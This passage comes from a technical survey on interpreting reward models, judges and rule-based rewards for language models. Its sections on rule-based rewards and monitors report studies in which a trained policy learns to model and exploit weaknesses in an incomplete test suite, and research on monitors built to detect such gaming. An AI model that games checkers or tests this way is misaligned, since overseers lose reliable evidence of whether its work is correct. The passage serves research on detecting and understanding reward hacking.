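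For such uses, a fair test compares the probe with other ways of using the labels. With 256 labels, the probe raised average accuracy over four judges and three benchmarks from 0.550 to 0.634. Fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, raised it to 0.724. The probe did better than full fine-tuning of one 24-billion-parameter judge on 3,349 labels (0.753 against 0.659), but Mukherjee and Sitaram hadn't tuned that training recipe.

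A probe meant to describe the evaluator should instead be trained to predict the evaluator's own score or verdict, including its mistakes. On LLMBar, such a probe should agree with the judge on the pairs where the judge disagrees with people. If removing the probe's direction changed those verdicts and removing random directions did not, the probe would have identified something that influences the judge's errors.

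## Rule-based rewards: explaining the policy when there is no reward network

A generative judge computes its verdict inside a neural network, but a rule-based reward comes from a program that anyone can read, so the network left to explain is the policy trained on the program's scores.

### What the rule shows and what stays hidden

Suppose a rule gives one point for a correct final answer and one for the required format. Wrong answer B in the first section earned 0 + 1 = 1 under such a rule, and the two terms are the exact contributions of the two clauses. In any rule of the form $R = \sum_i w_i c_i$, clause $i$ contributes $w_i c_i$.

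Some rule-based rewards are not sums of separate contributions. If a program gets a point only for passing every test and it fails two, fixing one failure leaves the reward at 0. Any division of the lost point between the two failures is a convention. But the researcher can still run the checker on every combination of fixes and see the exact reward for each.

A test suite has no hidden states to probe. The policy doesn't use the suite's score when it writes a response; the score only determines the size and direction of the updates to the policy's weights during training. A probe on the policy can therefore read, at best, something the policy represents about its answer, its chances of success or the checker, rather than the reward itself.

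These quantities can differ, as in this invented example of four programs a policy might write for one sorting problem. The checker's tests are incomplete.

| Program | Correct | Checker's score | Human rating | Policy's chance of a passing score before it starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General and clear | Yes | 1 | High | 0.6 |
| General but hard to read | Yes | 1 | Low | 0.6 |
| Works only on inputs like those in the tests | No | 1 | Medium | 0.6 |
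| General and clear, in the wrong format | Yes | 0 | High | 0.6 |

The last column is the same in every row because it depends on the problem and the policy, not on the program the policy then writes.

With ordinary data, a researcher may not be able to tell whether a probe has found correctness or the checker's score. If the checker is right about 95% of solutions, a probe that reads correctness perfectly will also predict the checker's score with 95% accuracy. To tell the two apart, the researcher needs solutions that the checker scores incorrectly.

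A rule explains only part of the reward when a model grades its clauses, as in the safety rules of Mu and colleagues. If "uses judgmental language" has a weight of −2 and the grader gives it 0.7, the clause subtracts 1.4 points. The rule fully explains how 0.7 became −1.4, but explaining the 0.7 requires the methods for generative judges.

### How a policy comes to represent its checker

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, studied a policy whose checker could reward incorrect solutions. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on programming problems, rewarding it for the share of tests it passed in an incomplete suite with three known weaknesses. A complete suite, not used in training, measured correctness. They counted a solution as gaming if it scored at least 0.8 on the incomplete suite and below 0.1 on the complete one.

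The score on the incomplete suite rose to 0.86. The score on the complete suite peaked at 0.49 around step 100, then fell to 0.12 as the share of solutions that gamed the tests rose to about 65%.

At each checkpoint, Beigi and colleagues also asked the model whether each of a fixed set of solutions solved the task, whether a limited checker would accept it, and how it could pass without solving the task. Two other language models scored the answers from 0 to 5. Scores crossed the chosen threshold at step 27 for judging correctness, step 47 for predicting acceptance and step 103 for explaining the checker's weakness. Gaming stayed above 25% from step 164 onward.

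Beigi and colleagues conclude that the policy learns to model the checker before exploiting it. Their scores are weaker evidence for this than the conclusion suggests. The scoring instructions reward clear and specific answers, and the scorers don't see any test results, so a confident wrong assessment can score as high as a right one. The questions also mention a limited checker, which may prompt reasoning that the policy doesn't do when it writes a solution.

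Training did change the answers, however. The joint score, the share of gamed solutions for which all three answers scored at least 4, rose from about 0.15 to 0.78. It also helped forecast gaming. Among checkpoints where less than 5% of solutions were gamed, the gaming rate 20 steps later was 5% if the joint score was low and 37% if it was high. Since the joint score and the gaming rate both rise during training, a forecast based on the step number alone would be a useful baseline.

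They recorded the hidden state at the end of each question, just before the model answered. For each question, they subtracted the average state before low-scoring answers from the average before high-scoring ones. On new examples, the three resulting directions ranked a high-scoring case above a lower-scoring one 85% to 90% of the time. These directions predict the answer the model is about to write, but they don't show that the model has a correct estimate of either test score, because the labels didn't come from either score.

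Removing all three directions while the policy wrote solutions lowered the gaming rate by 26 percentage points, more than removing random directions did. It barely changed accuracy on coding problems without a checker (from 0.61 to 0.59), whereas removing a direction associated with coding success lowered accuracy to 0.44. But the policy also produced fewer partly correct solutions that passed the incomplete suite, and more that failed it. The directions therefore influence how well the policy satisfies the checker, not only whether it games the checker.

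### When the reward changes but the knowledge remains

Beigi and colleagues then copied the policy at about step 180, when 40% of its solutions gamed the tests, and continued training with different rewards. With the complete suite as the reward, gaming fell to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%, while the joint score stayed near 0.73. After 80 steps they restored the incomplete suite, and gaming returned to 25% in 22 steps. It had taken 164 steps to reach that level the first time.

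With random rewards, by contrast, gaming fell to between 4% and 7%, and the joint score dropped back towards 0.15. So the policy can lose this knowledge, but training on correct rewards didn't remove it.

Repairing two of the three weaknesses shifted gaming to the remaining one, which then accounted for 85% to 91% of cases. The policy's explanations of that weakness improved 12 to 17 steps before the policy began using it more. This suggests the policy had learned more than one fixed trick, although it had already encountered all three weaknesses in earlier training.

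When a scalar head is retrained on new labels, the projection onto its reward direction is the new reward by definition. A policy, however, can keep its knowledge of an old checker long after the reward has changed, so finding that knowledge doesn't show which reward the policy is now learning from. That knowledge doesn't determine behaviour either. An instruction-tuned Llama model with 8 billion parameters had a higher joint score than the Qwen model (0.82) but gamed the tests less often (48%).

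### Neurons that predict success

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, looked for a policy's expected success. With $s_t$ for the text so far and $R$ for the final reward, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise, this is

$$V(s_t) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[R \mid s_t]$$

A process reward model trained on success labels estimates this quantity. A small two-layer network learns to predict it from the policy's hidden states. The training pushes each estimate towards the next one and the last estimate towards the actual reward.

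They then discarded the inputs with the smallest weights in this network. Predictions stayed about as good when fewer than 1% of the hidden state's coordinates were kept, and they call these remaining coordinates "value neurons". Before the policy had written anything, predictions from these neurons ranked a problem it would solve above one it would fail 67% of the time, averaged over four models and two benchmarks. Ranking by question length alone achieved 62%, and it did better than the neurons on both benchmarks for one of the models. The neurons may therefore partly predict how hard a problem looks. At the end of a response, their ranking accuracy was mostly above 80%.

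Xu and colleagues tested whether the neurons matter by setting 1% of the coordinates in a single layer to zero. The table shows how accurately a 7-billion-parameter model then solved mathematics problems; its accuracy without any change was 75.2%.

| Coordinates set to zero | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value neurons | 37.0% | 13.6% | 29.4% | 1.2% |
| Random | 77.0% | 73.4% | 73.8% | 74.4% |
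| Chosen by Wanda, a method for finding important weights | 74.8% | 48.2% | 67.0% | 73.4% |

These coordinates are important to the computation, but the test doesn't show that they matter because they represent expected success. Zeroing any coordinates that mathematical reasoning depends on would also lower accuracy. A more specific test would set these coordinates to values typical of a likely success or failure, then check whether the model's confidence changed while its ability to solve problems stayed the same.

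Xu and colleagues cite a comparison with factual questions as evidence that the value neurons are specific to reward. Zeroing those in layer 2 lowered accuracy on grade-school mathematics from 93.0% to 52.8%, but changed accuracy on two tests of factual recall by less than 4 points. However, this difference may reflect answer length, because factual answers are short and a small disturbance can build up over a long solution. Correct answers to factual questions also earn the reward, so neurons that represent reward in general should matter there too. Xu and colleagues call their interventions preliminary and note that the selected neurons may change with the probe's training data and may overlap with coordinates that have unusually large activations.

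The neurons' positions overlap between related models. Two models trained with rule-based rewards each shared about 45% of their top 1% of coordinates with the base model they came from, where chance would give about 1%. They shared only 38% with each other. Much of the pattern therefore existed before this training and can't have been learned from the rule-based reward. It may reflect a general representation of difficulty or correctness, or the large activations that Xu and colleagues mention.

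A probe trained on competition mathematics with a Llama model also predicted success on grade-school problems, slightly better than question length did (0.692 against 0.661).

Xu and colleagues also describe "dopamine neurons", named after brain cells that respond to unexpected rewards. These neurons predict how much a paragraph changes the chance of success. To get labels, Xu and colleagues sampled continuations before and after each paragraph and kept only paragraphs that changed the estimated chance by more than 0.3. For these paragraphs, the correlation between predicted and measured changes averaged 0.28 across layers.

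Before fitting this probe, they subtracted each coordinate's average over the whole response, including the text after the paragraph. If activations drop after a mistake, this average contains information about whether a mistake comes later. The correlation may therefore overstate what the model represents when it writes the paragraph.

The predictions were still useful for choosing among four candidate paragraphs at each point in a solution. Choosing this way gave an average accuracy of 72.3% over three models, compared with 66.1% for choosing at random and 67.3% for choosing by the model's own probability that a candidate was correct.

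### Monitors for gaming

A monitor has the more practical aim of detecting gaming while a model writes. In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) fine-tuned two versions of each of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, one on ordinary instruction data and the other on examples of gaming. They trained sparse autoencoders on the last four layers, then trained linear classifiers to identify which version had produced a token's features. The monitor averages the classifiers' probabilities over tokens and layers.

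They tested it on unseen versions trained with 5%, 10%, 50% or 90% gaming examples. The average probability generally rose with the share of gaming examples. The F1 scores on these versions, measured against GPT-4o's labels for the answers, ranged from 0.76 to 0.95.

The monitor generalises to new mixtures, but it may not be detecting gaming. Its labels record which version wrote a token, so an honest sentence from the gaming version still counts as gaming. The two training sets may also differ in topic, length and style, and a mixed version would pick up more of those differences as the share of gaming examples grew. A better control would be a version trained on honest answers to the gaming prompts, written in the same style as the gaming answers.

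The F1 scores don't settle this, because they depend on how common gaming is. If 80% of a version's answers game the task, a monitor that flags every answer has an F1 score of 0.89. For Qwen, the monitor scored only 0.78 on the version trained entirely on gaming examples, even though it had learned from that version. If the monitor flagged every answer, this score would mean GPT-4o classified about 64% of them as gaming.

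Wilhelm and colleagues describe fine-tuning on example data in their main text but name a reinforcement learning algorithm in the appendix. If the models only imitated examples, they were trained without a reward signal, and the monitor can't be detecting a representation of one. The monitor's signal also changed differently across models during written reasoning, falling over time in Llama and rising towards the end in Qwen.

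Labels for individual responses give a clearer target. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) trains probes on responses from a base model and from three policies that had learned to game their reward. Each environment's checker labels the responses. A probe can still learn to identify which model wrote a response, rather than whether it games the reward, if most of the gaming comes from the trained policies and most of the honest work from the base model. Comparing honest and gamed responses from the same policy would prevent this.

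*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) builds opportunities for gaming into test environments, along with a fixed check for whether a model took one. The resulting label is as readable as the reward and isn't affected by the errors of a language-model judge.

### How one final score becomes step credit

Probing shows what a policy represents after training. One can also ask which parts of its responses the training reinforced. The answer seems simple for GRPO, the group-based procedure DeepSeek-AI used to train DeepSeek-R1. GRPO gives every token in a response the same credit, the normalised reward $A_i = (r_i - \bar r)/s$, where $\bar r$ and $s$ are the group's mean and standard deviation.

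Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, show that responses with a common beginning change this picture. Suppose a set $S$ of responses in the group starts with the same tokens. The policy gives those tokens the same probabilities in every response, so their credits add up:

$$\sum_{i\in S} A_i = |S|\,\frac{\bar r_S - \bar r}{s}$$

Here $\bar r_S$ is the mean reward of the responses in $S$. Their shared beginning gets credit based on this mean, which is a sample estimate of expected success from that point. A checker that scores only the final answer thus produces step rewards without a process reward model.

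In a group of six responses, suppose three begin the same way and earn rewards of 1, 0 and 0, while the other three earn 0.5 each. The group's mean is 0.42 and its standard deviation is 0.38, so the best response gets a credit of +1.55. But the three responses with the shared opening have a mean reward of only 0.33, so each opening token gets an average credit of −0.22, counted three times, once for each response. The update therefore makes the opening of the best response less likely and the rest of it more likely.

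The proof assumes that every token in the group has equal weight in the loss and that the policy makes one update per batch. In training runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, 99.8% of groups of six contained responses with a common beginning. This figure is a poor measure of how much text gets step credit, because a single shared token is enough for a group to count. The share of text that gets step credit grew during training as the responses became more alike.

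Sullivan and Koller also divide each token's credit by the number of responses that share it, so that common openings don't count several times. This raised average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks in three of four comparisons.

The result concerns only the update, not the policy's hidden states. Uniform credit for each response and separate credit for each step describe the same objective, so neither is a more accurate account of what the reward credits. The step credit also depends on the sample, so the same opening could get positive credit with six other responses to the same problem.

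### Which tokens a checker's information affects

Many tasks use several checkers. A database query, for example, may earn separate rewards for its format, for running without an error and for returning the right result. In *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) try to assign credit for each reward to the tokens it concerns.

They run the policy again on a response it has already written. In one run, the prompt includes the information behind every checker, such as the required format, the error message and the correct query. In another, it omits the information for checker $k$. If $p_t^{\text{all}}$ and $p_t^{\setminus k}$ are the policy's predictions for token $t$ in the two runs, the token's relevance is

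$$q_{k,t} = \sqrt{\mathrm{JS}\big(p_t^{\text{all}}\,\|\,p_t^{\setminus k}\big)/\ln 2}$$

where JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. The relevance is 0 if the predictions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. Half of each reward's credit then follows the relevance scores, and the other half stays uniform.

Because the checkers are programs, Zhai and colleagues could compare the scores with the text each checker reads. They did this for 192 responses from each of two models. These are some of the results for Qwen2.5-7B.

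| Requirement | Share of relevance on the text the checker reads | Share of tokens in that text |
|---|---|---|
| End with a given phrase | 39.6% | 4.4% |
| Include a title | 24.5% | 3.2% |
| Use a keyword | 8.6% | 2.7% |
| Use bullet points | 89.4% | 86.3% |
| All requirements met | 27.6% | 10.1% |

The scores favour the text that the checker reads, but nearly three quarters of the relevance falls on text that it doesn't read. This is not necessarily a mistake, because earlier words can prepare for a required ending. But it shows that the method measures how the policy's predictions depend on the checker's information, not how the reward depends on the tokens.

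A word's relevance and its effect on the reward can be very different. Suppose a rule requires a letter to end with "Yours sincerely", and the policy ends every letter that way whether or not the prompt asks for it. Removing the requirement from the prompt hardly changes the policy's predictions, so the closing words have a relevance near 0. Yet deleting them would lose the whole reward. If the rule is coded, a researcher can measure the effect on the reward exactly by editing the response and running the checker again.

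Placing the credit this way helped training. On database queries, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 73.2%, compared with 71.6% when each reward's credit was spread evenly. Shuffling the relevance weights within each response lowered the result to 71.0%, so the gain depended on where the credit went. The shuffling test is better evidence than a training gain alone, though it doesn't show that the tokens with the most relevance caused the reward.

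Zhai and colleagues note that the method can't locate rewards such as response length, which no particular token determines. They haven't tested it on clauses that a language model grades. Those grades may depend only partly on the clause's text, since the grader can also respond to surface cues the clause doesn't mention.

### What "the model represents reward" can mean here

A scalar reward model represents reward by construction, because its reward is a projection of the final hidden state. A policy trained with rule-based rewards has no such projection, so what it means to say that the policy represents reward depends on the labels used to train the probe.

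| Study | Labels | What the probe predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Beigi and colleagues | Scores for the model's written answers | What the model will say about correctness and the checker |
| Xu and colleagues | The final reward, or changes in the chance of earning it | Expected success under the current policy |
| Wilhelm and colleagues | The version that wrote the text | Which training data shaped the model |
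| *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* | The checker's verdict on each response | Whether a response games the reward |

None of these is a preference between responses. Before the policy starts writing, its expected success depends only on the prompt. A scalar head trained on comparisons learns only the differences between responses to the same prompt. A value probe and a scalar head could therefore both be perfectly accurate at the start of a response yet share no information.

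Later in a response, expected success does distinguish better continuations from worse ones, but it still depends on the policy's skill. Xu and colleagues therefore expect that their probes may need refitting when the policy changes substantially.

When a checker has weaknesses, expected success can also mean either the chance of solving the task or the chance of passing the checker. Xu and colleagues tested their neurons on problems where a right answer almost always earns the reward, so their results can't distinguish between the two. A researcher could do so with the policies that Beigi and colleagues trained, by fitting one value probe to the incomplete suite's scores and another to the complete suite's. On gamed solutions, the first probe should predict success and the second failure. If setting the first probe's neurons to their high values made the policy keep a gamed solution that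 it would otherwise revise, that would be evidence that the policy acts on an estimate of the checker's score.

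## Which failures are shared and which belong to one kind

Researchers can edit a response and see how its score changes under any kind of reward signal, even a checker written in plain code, which they can't patch or probe. Methods that need only a score are therefore a natural way to test whether two kinds fail in the same way.

### Rewriting a response twice

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a reward model favours long answers. Comparing the average scores of long and short answers in a dataset mixes length with everything that accompanies it, since long answers may also be better researched. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, estimate a causal effect instead. If $y(1)$ and $y(0)$ are versions of the same response with and without some attribute, the effect of the attribute on the reward $R$ is

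$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y(1)) - R(x,y(0))\big]$$

Only one of the two versions of a text exists, so GPT-4o writes the other, but it also changes things it wasn't asked to change. In one example, a film review full of typos begins with a vowel and scores −7.6. GPT-4o rewrites it to begin with a consonant and also corrects the typos, and the score rises to −5.6. Comparing the two scores attributes the whole 2-point rise to the first letter, although the corrected typos may explain some or all of it.

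RATE's remedy is to rewrite the rewrite. GPT-4o makes the review begin with a vowel again, and this version, which has no typos either, also scores −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites gives an effect of 0. If $\text{Re}(y,w)$ is a rewrite of $y$ that sets the attribute to $w$, the estimate for a response that has the attribute is

$$\delta = R\big(x,\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y,0),1)\big) - R\big(x,\text{Re}(y,0)\big)$$

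For a response without the attribute, the rewrites go in the opposite order. The average over many responses is an unbiased estimate if the rewriter's unintended changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and their effect on the reward simply adds to the attribute's effect.

Reber and colleagues tested RATE where they had good reason to expect an effect near zero. As they added more typos to the reviews that began with a vowel, the estimates from the simple comparison and the single rewrite moved away from zero, while RATE's stayed close to it. They also treated a sentiment classifier as a reward model and measured the effect of length. RATE's estimate again stayed stable when they made long reviews more likely to be positive.

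RATE found much smaller effects of length than the simple comparison did on scalar reward models in actual use. One of these models was developed to remove length bias and other biases from an earlier model, and its improvement on length also looked smaller under RATE. Much of the apparent length bias may therefore come from the evaluation data.

The procedure doesn't require a scalar head, but the second assumption is less plausible for some other kinds of reward. For example, a checker might give 1 point only if the answer is correct and in a box. If all the original responses have a box, correctness adds a full point to them. But if the rewriter drops the box half the time, RATE would estimate the effect of correctness as 0.5, because a correct answer without a box earns nothing. An implied reward could violate the assumption more subtly, since each token's log-ratio depends on the words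 before it.

### Edits that reverse a preference

*Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (Jiang, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) explains a reward model's preferences one comparison at a time. GPT-4o edits the preferred response to make it worse in one respect, or the other response to make it better. It does this for 15 attributes, including correctness, harmlessness and verbosity. An edited response is called a counterfactual if it reverses the model's preference and a semifactual if it doesn't.

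In one example, a student asks for advice about school exams. Making the preferred answer vaguer lowers its reward but keeps it above the other answer's, while editing it to encourage cheating makes the model prefer the other answer. Over many comparisons, the share of edits to an attribute that reverse the preference summarises how sensitive the model is to that attribute.

Testing whether an edit reverses a preference avoids the problem of incompatible scales, because a reversal means the same thing for a scalar head, an implied reward and a judge that gives only verdicts. However, a reversal depends on both how sensitive the model is to the edit and how close the two responses were to begin with. An edit that lowers the preferred response's score by 1 point reverses a preference with a gap of 0.5 but not one with a gap of 2. Jiang and colleagues tested only three scalar models with at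 most 1.4 billion parameters, so the advantage across kinds of reward signal is so far theoretical.

An explanation of this type can also fail to predict how editing a response changes its score. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests this by adding the supposedly rewarded behaviour to the lower-scoring response, which should raise its score, and removing it from the higher-scoring one, which should lower its score. On three scalar models, explanations from the contrastive method passed both halves of the test only 19–23% of the time, compared with 35–38% for explanations that GPT-4o wrote directly. Explanations from a smaller model trained on the results of such tests passed 38–48% of the time.

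The ranking of the methods is more informative than their success rates. If edits raised or lowered scores at random, each half of the test would succeed about 50% of the time. The contrastive explanations passed each half only 25–30% of the time, so the test probably also counts something other than a change in the wrong direction as a failure. The test also relies on single rewrites, so the side changes that RATE corrects for can affect its results.

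### Every word as an answer

Rewriting tests only the attributes that researchers think to check. A more open-ended method is to give a reward model a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and score every token in the vocabulary as the answer. A 2025 study used this method to compare ten scalar reward models built on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. It found that the models overvalued common words and that their rankings depended on how the question was framed. The choice of base model explained 27% of the variance in how much the rankings differed. One developer had trained a Gemma-based and a Llama-based model on the same preferences, but the Gemma-based model scored variants of "Love" highest, while the Llama-based model favored variants of "Freedom".

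The same team followed this up in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026). They used psychologists' lists of words about agency, such as "success" and "skills", and about communion, such as "love" and "friends". Across 27 questions about the best thing, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and communion words lower. Across 27 questions about the worst thing, the pattern reversed. The differences were medium-sized, from 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations.

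The underlying language models differ in the same way. Before any reward training, Llama 3.2 ranked agency words higher by probability than Gemma 2 did, while Gemma 2 ranked communion words higher. To see how much of this difference remains after reward training, Christian and colleagues trained scalar heads on both models with the same data and settings. In a run on 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed early but stopped closing about a third of the way through. With about 100,000 comparisons from another dataset, it mostly disappeared, but a similar gap remained between Qwen-based models and those based on Llama and Gemma.

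A likely reason is that preference data rarely compare "love" with "freedom". Many reward functions therefore fit the data equally well, and the pretrained model's representations help determine which one training produces. However, single words are an unusual kind of response, and the differences may matter less in long answers, where many other properties affect the score.

### From two base models to an implied reward

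Christian and colleagues also expressed the difference between the two families as an implied reward, with Gemma as the reference model and Llama as the policy. The raw log-ratio is extreme for many tokens that neither model would ever write. They therefore weighted it by the average of the two probabilities, $p$ under Gemma and $q$ under Llama:

$$s = \tfrac12(p+q)(\log q - \log p)$$

A token whose probability rises from $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-7}$ has a log-ratio of 4.6 but a weighted score of only about 0.0000002. One that rises from 0.1 to 0.3 has a log-ratio of 1.1 and a weighted score of 0.22.

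For the question about the greatest thing, "Freedom" had the highest weighted score among the 85,517 shared tokens, and "Love" had the second lowest, just above a formatting mark. "Freedom" also scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Llama and a Gemma model. The scores split the same way as the trained heads, although this comparison covers only the pattern, not the heads' individual scores. This match is also not independent evidence of inheritance, because the scores come from the same kind of probabilities that had already shown the split.

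Neither model in these pairs was trained from the other with DPO, so the result doesn't show that a DPO-trained model's implied reward has inherited values. The effect may be weaker in that reward, because any leaning the policy shares with its reference model cancels out.

In the simplified setting of Razin and colleagues' theorem, the implicit reward leaves tokens that never appear in training tied, while a scalar head ranks them by the hidden states it inherited. Ordinary DPO also changes the hidden states, which could break the tie. One could test this by searching the vocabulary with a DPO-trained model and a scalar head that share a base model and training data. The search would take little compute for the implicit reward, because one run each of the DPO-trained model and its reference model gives the log-ratio of every possible next token.

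For a judge that compares answers in pairs, an exhaustive search over the same vocabulary would take about 3.7 billion comparisons, even if each pair were shown in only one order. A researcher would have to score each word separately or compare every word with the same fixed alternative.

### What scalar models memorise

Other failures come from the preference data. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, measure how much a model's success on a particular comparison depends on having trained on it:

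$$\text{memorisation} = P(\text{correct}\mid\text{pair in training}) - P(\text{correct}\mid\text{pair held out})$$

If a model gives the preferred response a probability of 0.95 after training on the pair and 0.55 after training without it, its memorisation of that pair is 0.40. To estimate both probabilities, the researchers trained scalar models with 1 billion parameters on 25 random subsets of each of two datasets. Each pair was in 20 subsets and missing from five. They then looked for properties of the pairs that predicted the results.

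The models fitted a pair more strongly when people clearly preferred one response, but a clear preference barely helped on held-out pairs. Verhoeven and colleagues call this a misuse of memorisation, since a good model should memorise difficult pairs and recognise easy ones by general rules. In one dataset, the training loss included the strength of people's preferences, which accounts for part of this result, but the pattern also appeared in the other dataset, where the loss didn't include it.

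The reward models also learned patterns that came from how the data was collected. One dataset contains responses from 21 language models, and which of them wrote each response was the strongest predictor of memorisation. The reward models favoured the language models whose responses people liked on average, and had to memorise the exceptions. In the other dataset, the reward models did worse on held-out comparisons from less educated users, nearly all of whom had joined in a second round of recruitment.

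The reward models tended to favour longer, more complex and more compliant answers on unseen pairs, and memorised pairs in which people had preferred a brief answer or a refusal. RATE found smaller length effects, but the two results may be compatible. Verhoeven and colleagues report associations, so the models may be responding to other differences between long and short answers rather than to length itself.

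Verhoeven and colleagues suggest studying DPO-trained models next. Their measure needs only the probability that a model ranks a pair correctly, so it would mean the same thing for an implied reward. DPO's updates depend on matching tokens, which suggests that such a model might memorise more of the wording. The measure doesn't apply to a general model prompted to act as a judge, because there are no training comparisons to leave out.

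### The same altered responses for several kinds

The paraphrase experiment by Razin and colleagues comes closest to a common test. Its scalar heads, implied rewards and "Yes" judges had the same base models and training data, and all scored the same rewritten responses. Agrawal and colleagues compared process models with a general judge under less controlled conditions, so differences in training data could also explain the error rates.

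Generative judges can accept near-empty answers as correct. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025), ten existing judges did so at average rates from 0.1% to 66% on a general reasoning benchmark. Retraining on truncated answers labelled as wrong brought the rate close to zero. A program that extracts the final answer and compares it with the correct one would give these responses no credit, because they contain no answer to extract.

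Researchers could apply the same test to more kinds of reward signal by measuring the share of preferences that an edit reverses. They would have to keep the formula for combining a process model's step scores constant and run any pairwise judge with the responses in both orders. Otherwise, a difference between two kinds might only reflect the choice of formula or order.

### Two studies of attribution that disagree

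Score-only methods cannot show how a model arrives at its score. They give identical results for two networks with the same scores, such as the two addition networks in the section on transfer. They also measure only the net effect of an attribute on the score. If a longer answer gains 1 point through a feature for thoroughness and loses 1 point through a feature for padding, the measured effect of length is zero.

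Methods that examine the network's internals could separate those paths, but their results appear to conflict. The table compares three tests of whether attribution identifies components that affect the output when changed.

| | Nadaf | Mukherjee and Sitaram | Feldhus and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems | 2 scalar models | 41 judges, 5 scalar models | 5 judges |
| Attribution | Direct contribution | Direct contribution | Gradient estimate for each connection |
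| Intervention | Copy activations from the rejected response | Remove components | Restore the top-ranked connections |
| Result | Correlations of −0.26 and −0.03 | Correlations of 0.31 and 0.32 | Nearly full recovery in 21 of 25 cases |

The kind of reward signal doesn't explain why the first two studies disagree. Both measured scalar models, and Mukherjee and Sitaram got almost the same correlation for those as for judges. The choice of models doesn't obviously explain it either. Mukherjee and Sitaram's nine scalar models include ArmoRM and an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model, the two types that Nadaf tested, although they intervened on only five of the nine.

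Sample size explains part of the gap, since Nadaf used only three pairs of responses per model. The limited number of components within each pair is not enough to explain it. With 64 components, the standard error of a correlation is roughly 0.13, so Nadaf's lowest value, −0.445, is about six standard errors below 0.32. Either the pairs differ greatly from one another or the two procedures measure different things.

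The procedures differ in a way that would push Nadaf's correlations down. When the responses differ in length, Nadaf's patch can hide the effects of late components, which contribute most, and exaggerate those of early ones, as described in the section on scalar heads. Removing a component while the model reads a single text avoids this mismatch. The difference in procedure probably accounts for much of the difference in sign, but only a rerun of Nadaf's test with aligned responses could confirm this.

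Even without that problem, a correlation near 0.3 is low, and indirect effects are a good explanation. In the judges Mukherjee and Sitaram studied, estimates from stored activations correlated at 0.78 with the direct effects of interventions but only 0.66 with the total effects. More of the indirect effect ran through MLPs than through attention. The evidence therefore suggests that scalar heads and judges share this weakness, but the negative sign appeared only in one small test.

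The success of Feldhus and colleagues is compatible with this. Their gradient estimate includes effects that pass through later layers, which direct attribution omits. Their check is also easier to pass in one respect, because it tests only whether the top-ranked connections are jointly sufficient. In Gemma-3-27B, restoring five connections recovered the ratings of response helpfulness, so a ranking can pass this test even if it orders the other million connections badly.

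They also repeated the tracing in two models, using a different rule for passing gradients backwards, and found mostly the same shared components in the middle and later layers. The circuit is therefore less likely to be a product of one attribution formula. All five models are judges, so gradient attribution still needs the same check on scalar heads.

### Two depths near 0.9

The lens results look like a closer match between kinds, but the studies used different measures of when the preference appeared. In Nadaf's Skywork model, the gap between two scores first reached half its final size at 0.90 of the network's depth. In Mukherjee and Sitaram's judges, the lens first gave the final verdict at a median of 0.91 of the depth.

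Suppose the final gap is 2 points, and the lens shows gaps of 0.2, 0.8 and 1.3 at depths of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The verdict is already right at 0.5, but the gap doesn't reach half its final size until 0.9. A gap can't reach half its final size without having the right sign, so Nadaf's depth is never earlier for the same pair. The judges' depth would therefore probably be 0.91 or later if measured Nadaf's way.

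ArmoRM's depths of 0.64 to 0.78 are another reason not to treat 0.9 as typical of scalar heads, although the averaged reward direction may have affected them. Depth also varies with the task format. Patches changed the judges' pairwise verdicts at a median depth of 0.58, but when judges scored a single answer against a rubric, the decision formed at 0.9 to 1.0. Scalar heads also score one answer at a time, so comparing them with pairwise judges mixes the effect of the reward type with the effect of the format.

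The two figures may both be near 0.9 because both lenses are mismatched with intermediate states. The figures are not evidence that the two kinds of evaluator form preferences in the same way. A better comparison would define depth the same way for scalar heads and single-answer judges, and patch both.

### Failures by kind

Some failures depend on what a reward signal takes as input. A scorer that reads one response at a time can't be affected by the order of two responses. An answer checker ignores the reasoning steps, so it accepts faulty reasoning that ends in the right answer. A gap in a checker's rules can also spread, because a network trained on the checker's labels may learn to reward the same mistakes.

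In the table, "tested" means a study discussed in this or an earlier section measured the failure in that kind of reward signal. "Inferred" means the entry follows from how that kind works or from results on a related system, and "untested" means neither applies. The rule-based column covers only rewards computed by plain code.

| Failure | Scalar reward head | Process reward model | Implied reward | Rule-based reward | Generative judge |
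|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Tested: present, but smaller under RATE | Untested | Inferred: possible, since every token adds a term | Inferred: absent unless the code measures length | Tested: present, through pathways that interventions can weaken |
| Wording | Tested: some loss of accuracy on paraphrases | Tested: small effects of style, with other rewrites affecting models differently | Tested: preferences reversed in a controlled experiment | Inferred: absent if the program can still extract the answer | Tested: "Yes" judges behaved much like scalar heads |
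| Answer order | Inferred: absent | Inferred: absent | Inferred: absent | Inferred: absent | Tested: present in many judges that compare two responses |
| Plausible wrong steps | Untested, apart from a hand-picked example | Tested: models often accept them | Untested, apart from hand-picked examples | Inferred: accepted if only the final answer counts | Tested: present, at rates that vary by model |
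| Inherited values | Tested: present, and weaker with more preference data | Untested | Inferred: possibly weaker, since the reference model's leaning cancels | Inferred: absent from the reward, though the policy may have them | Inferred: likely, since the underlying language models have them |
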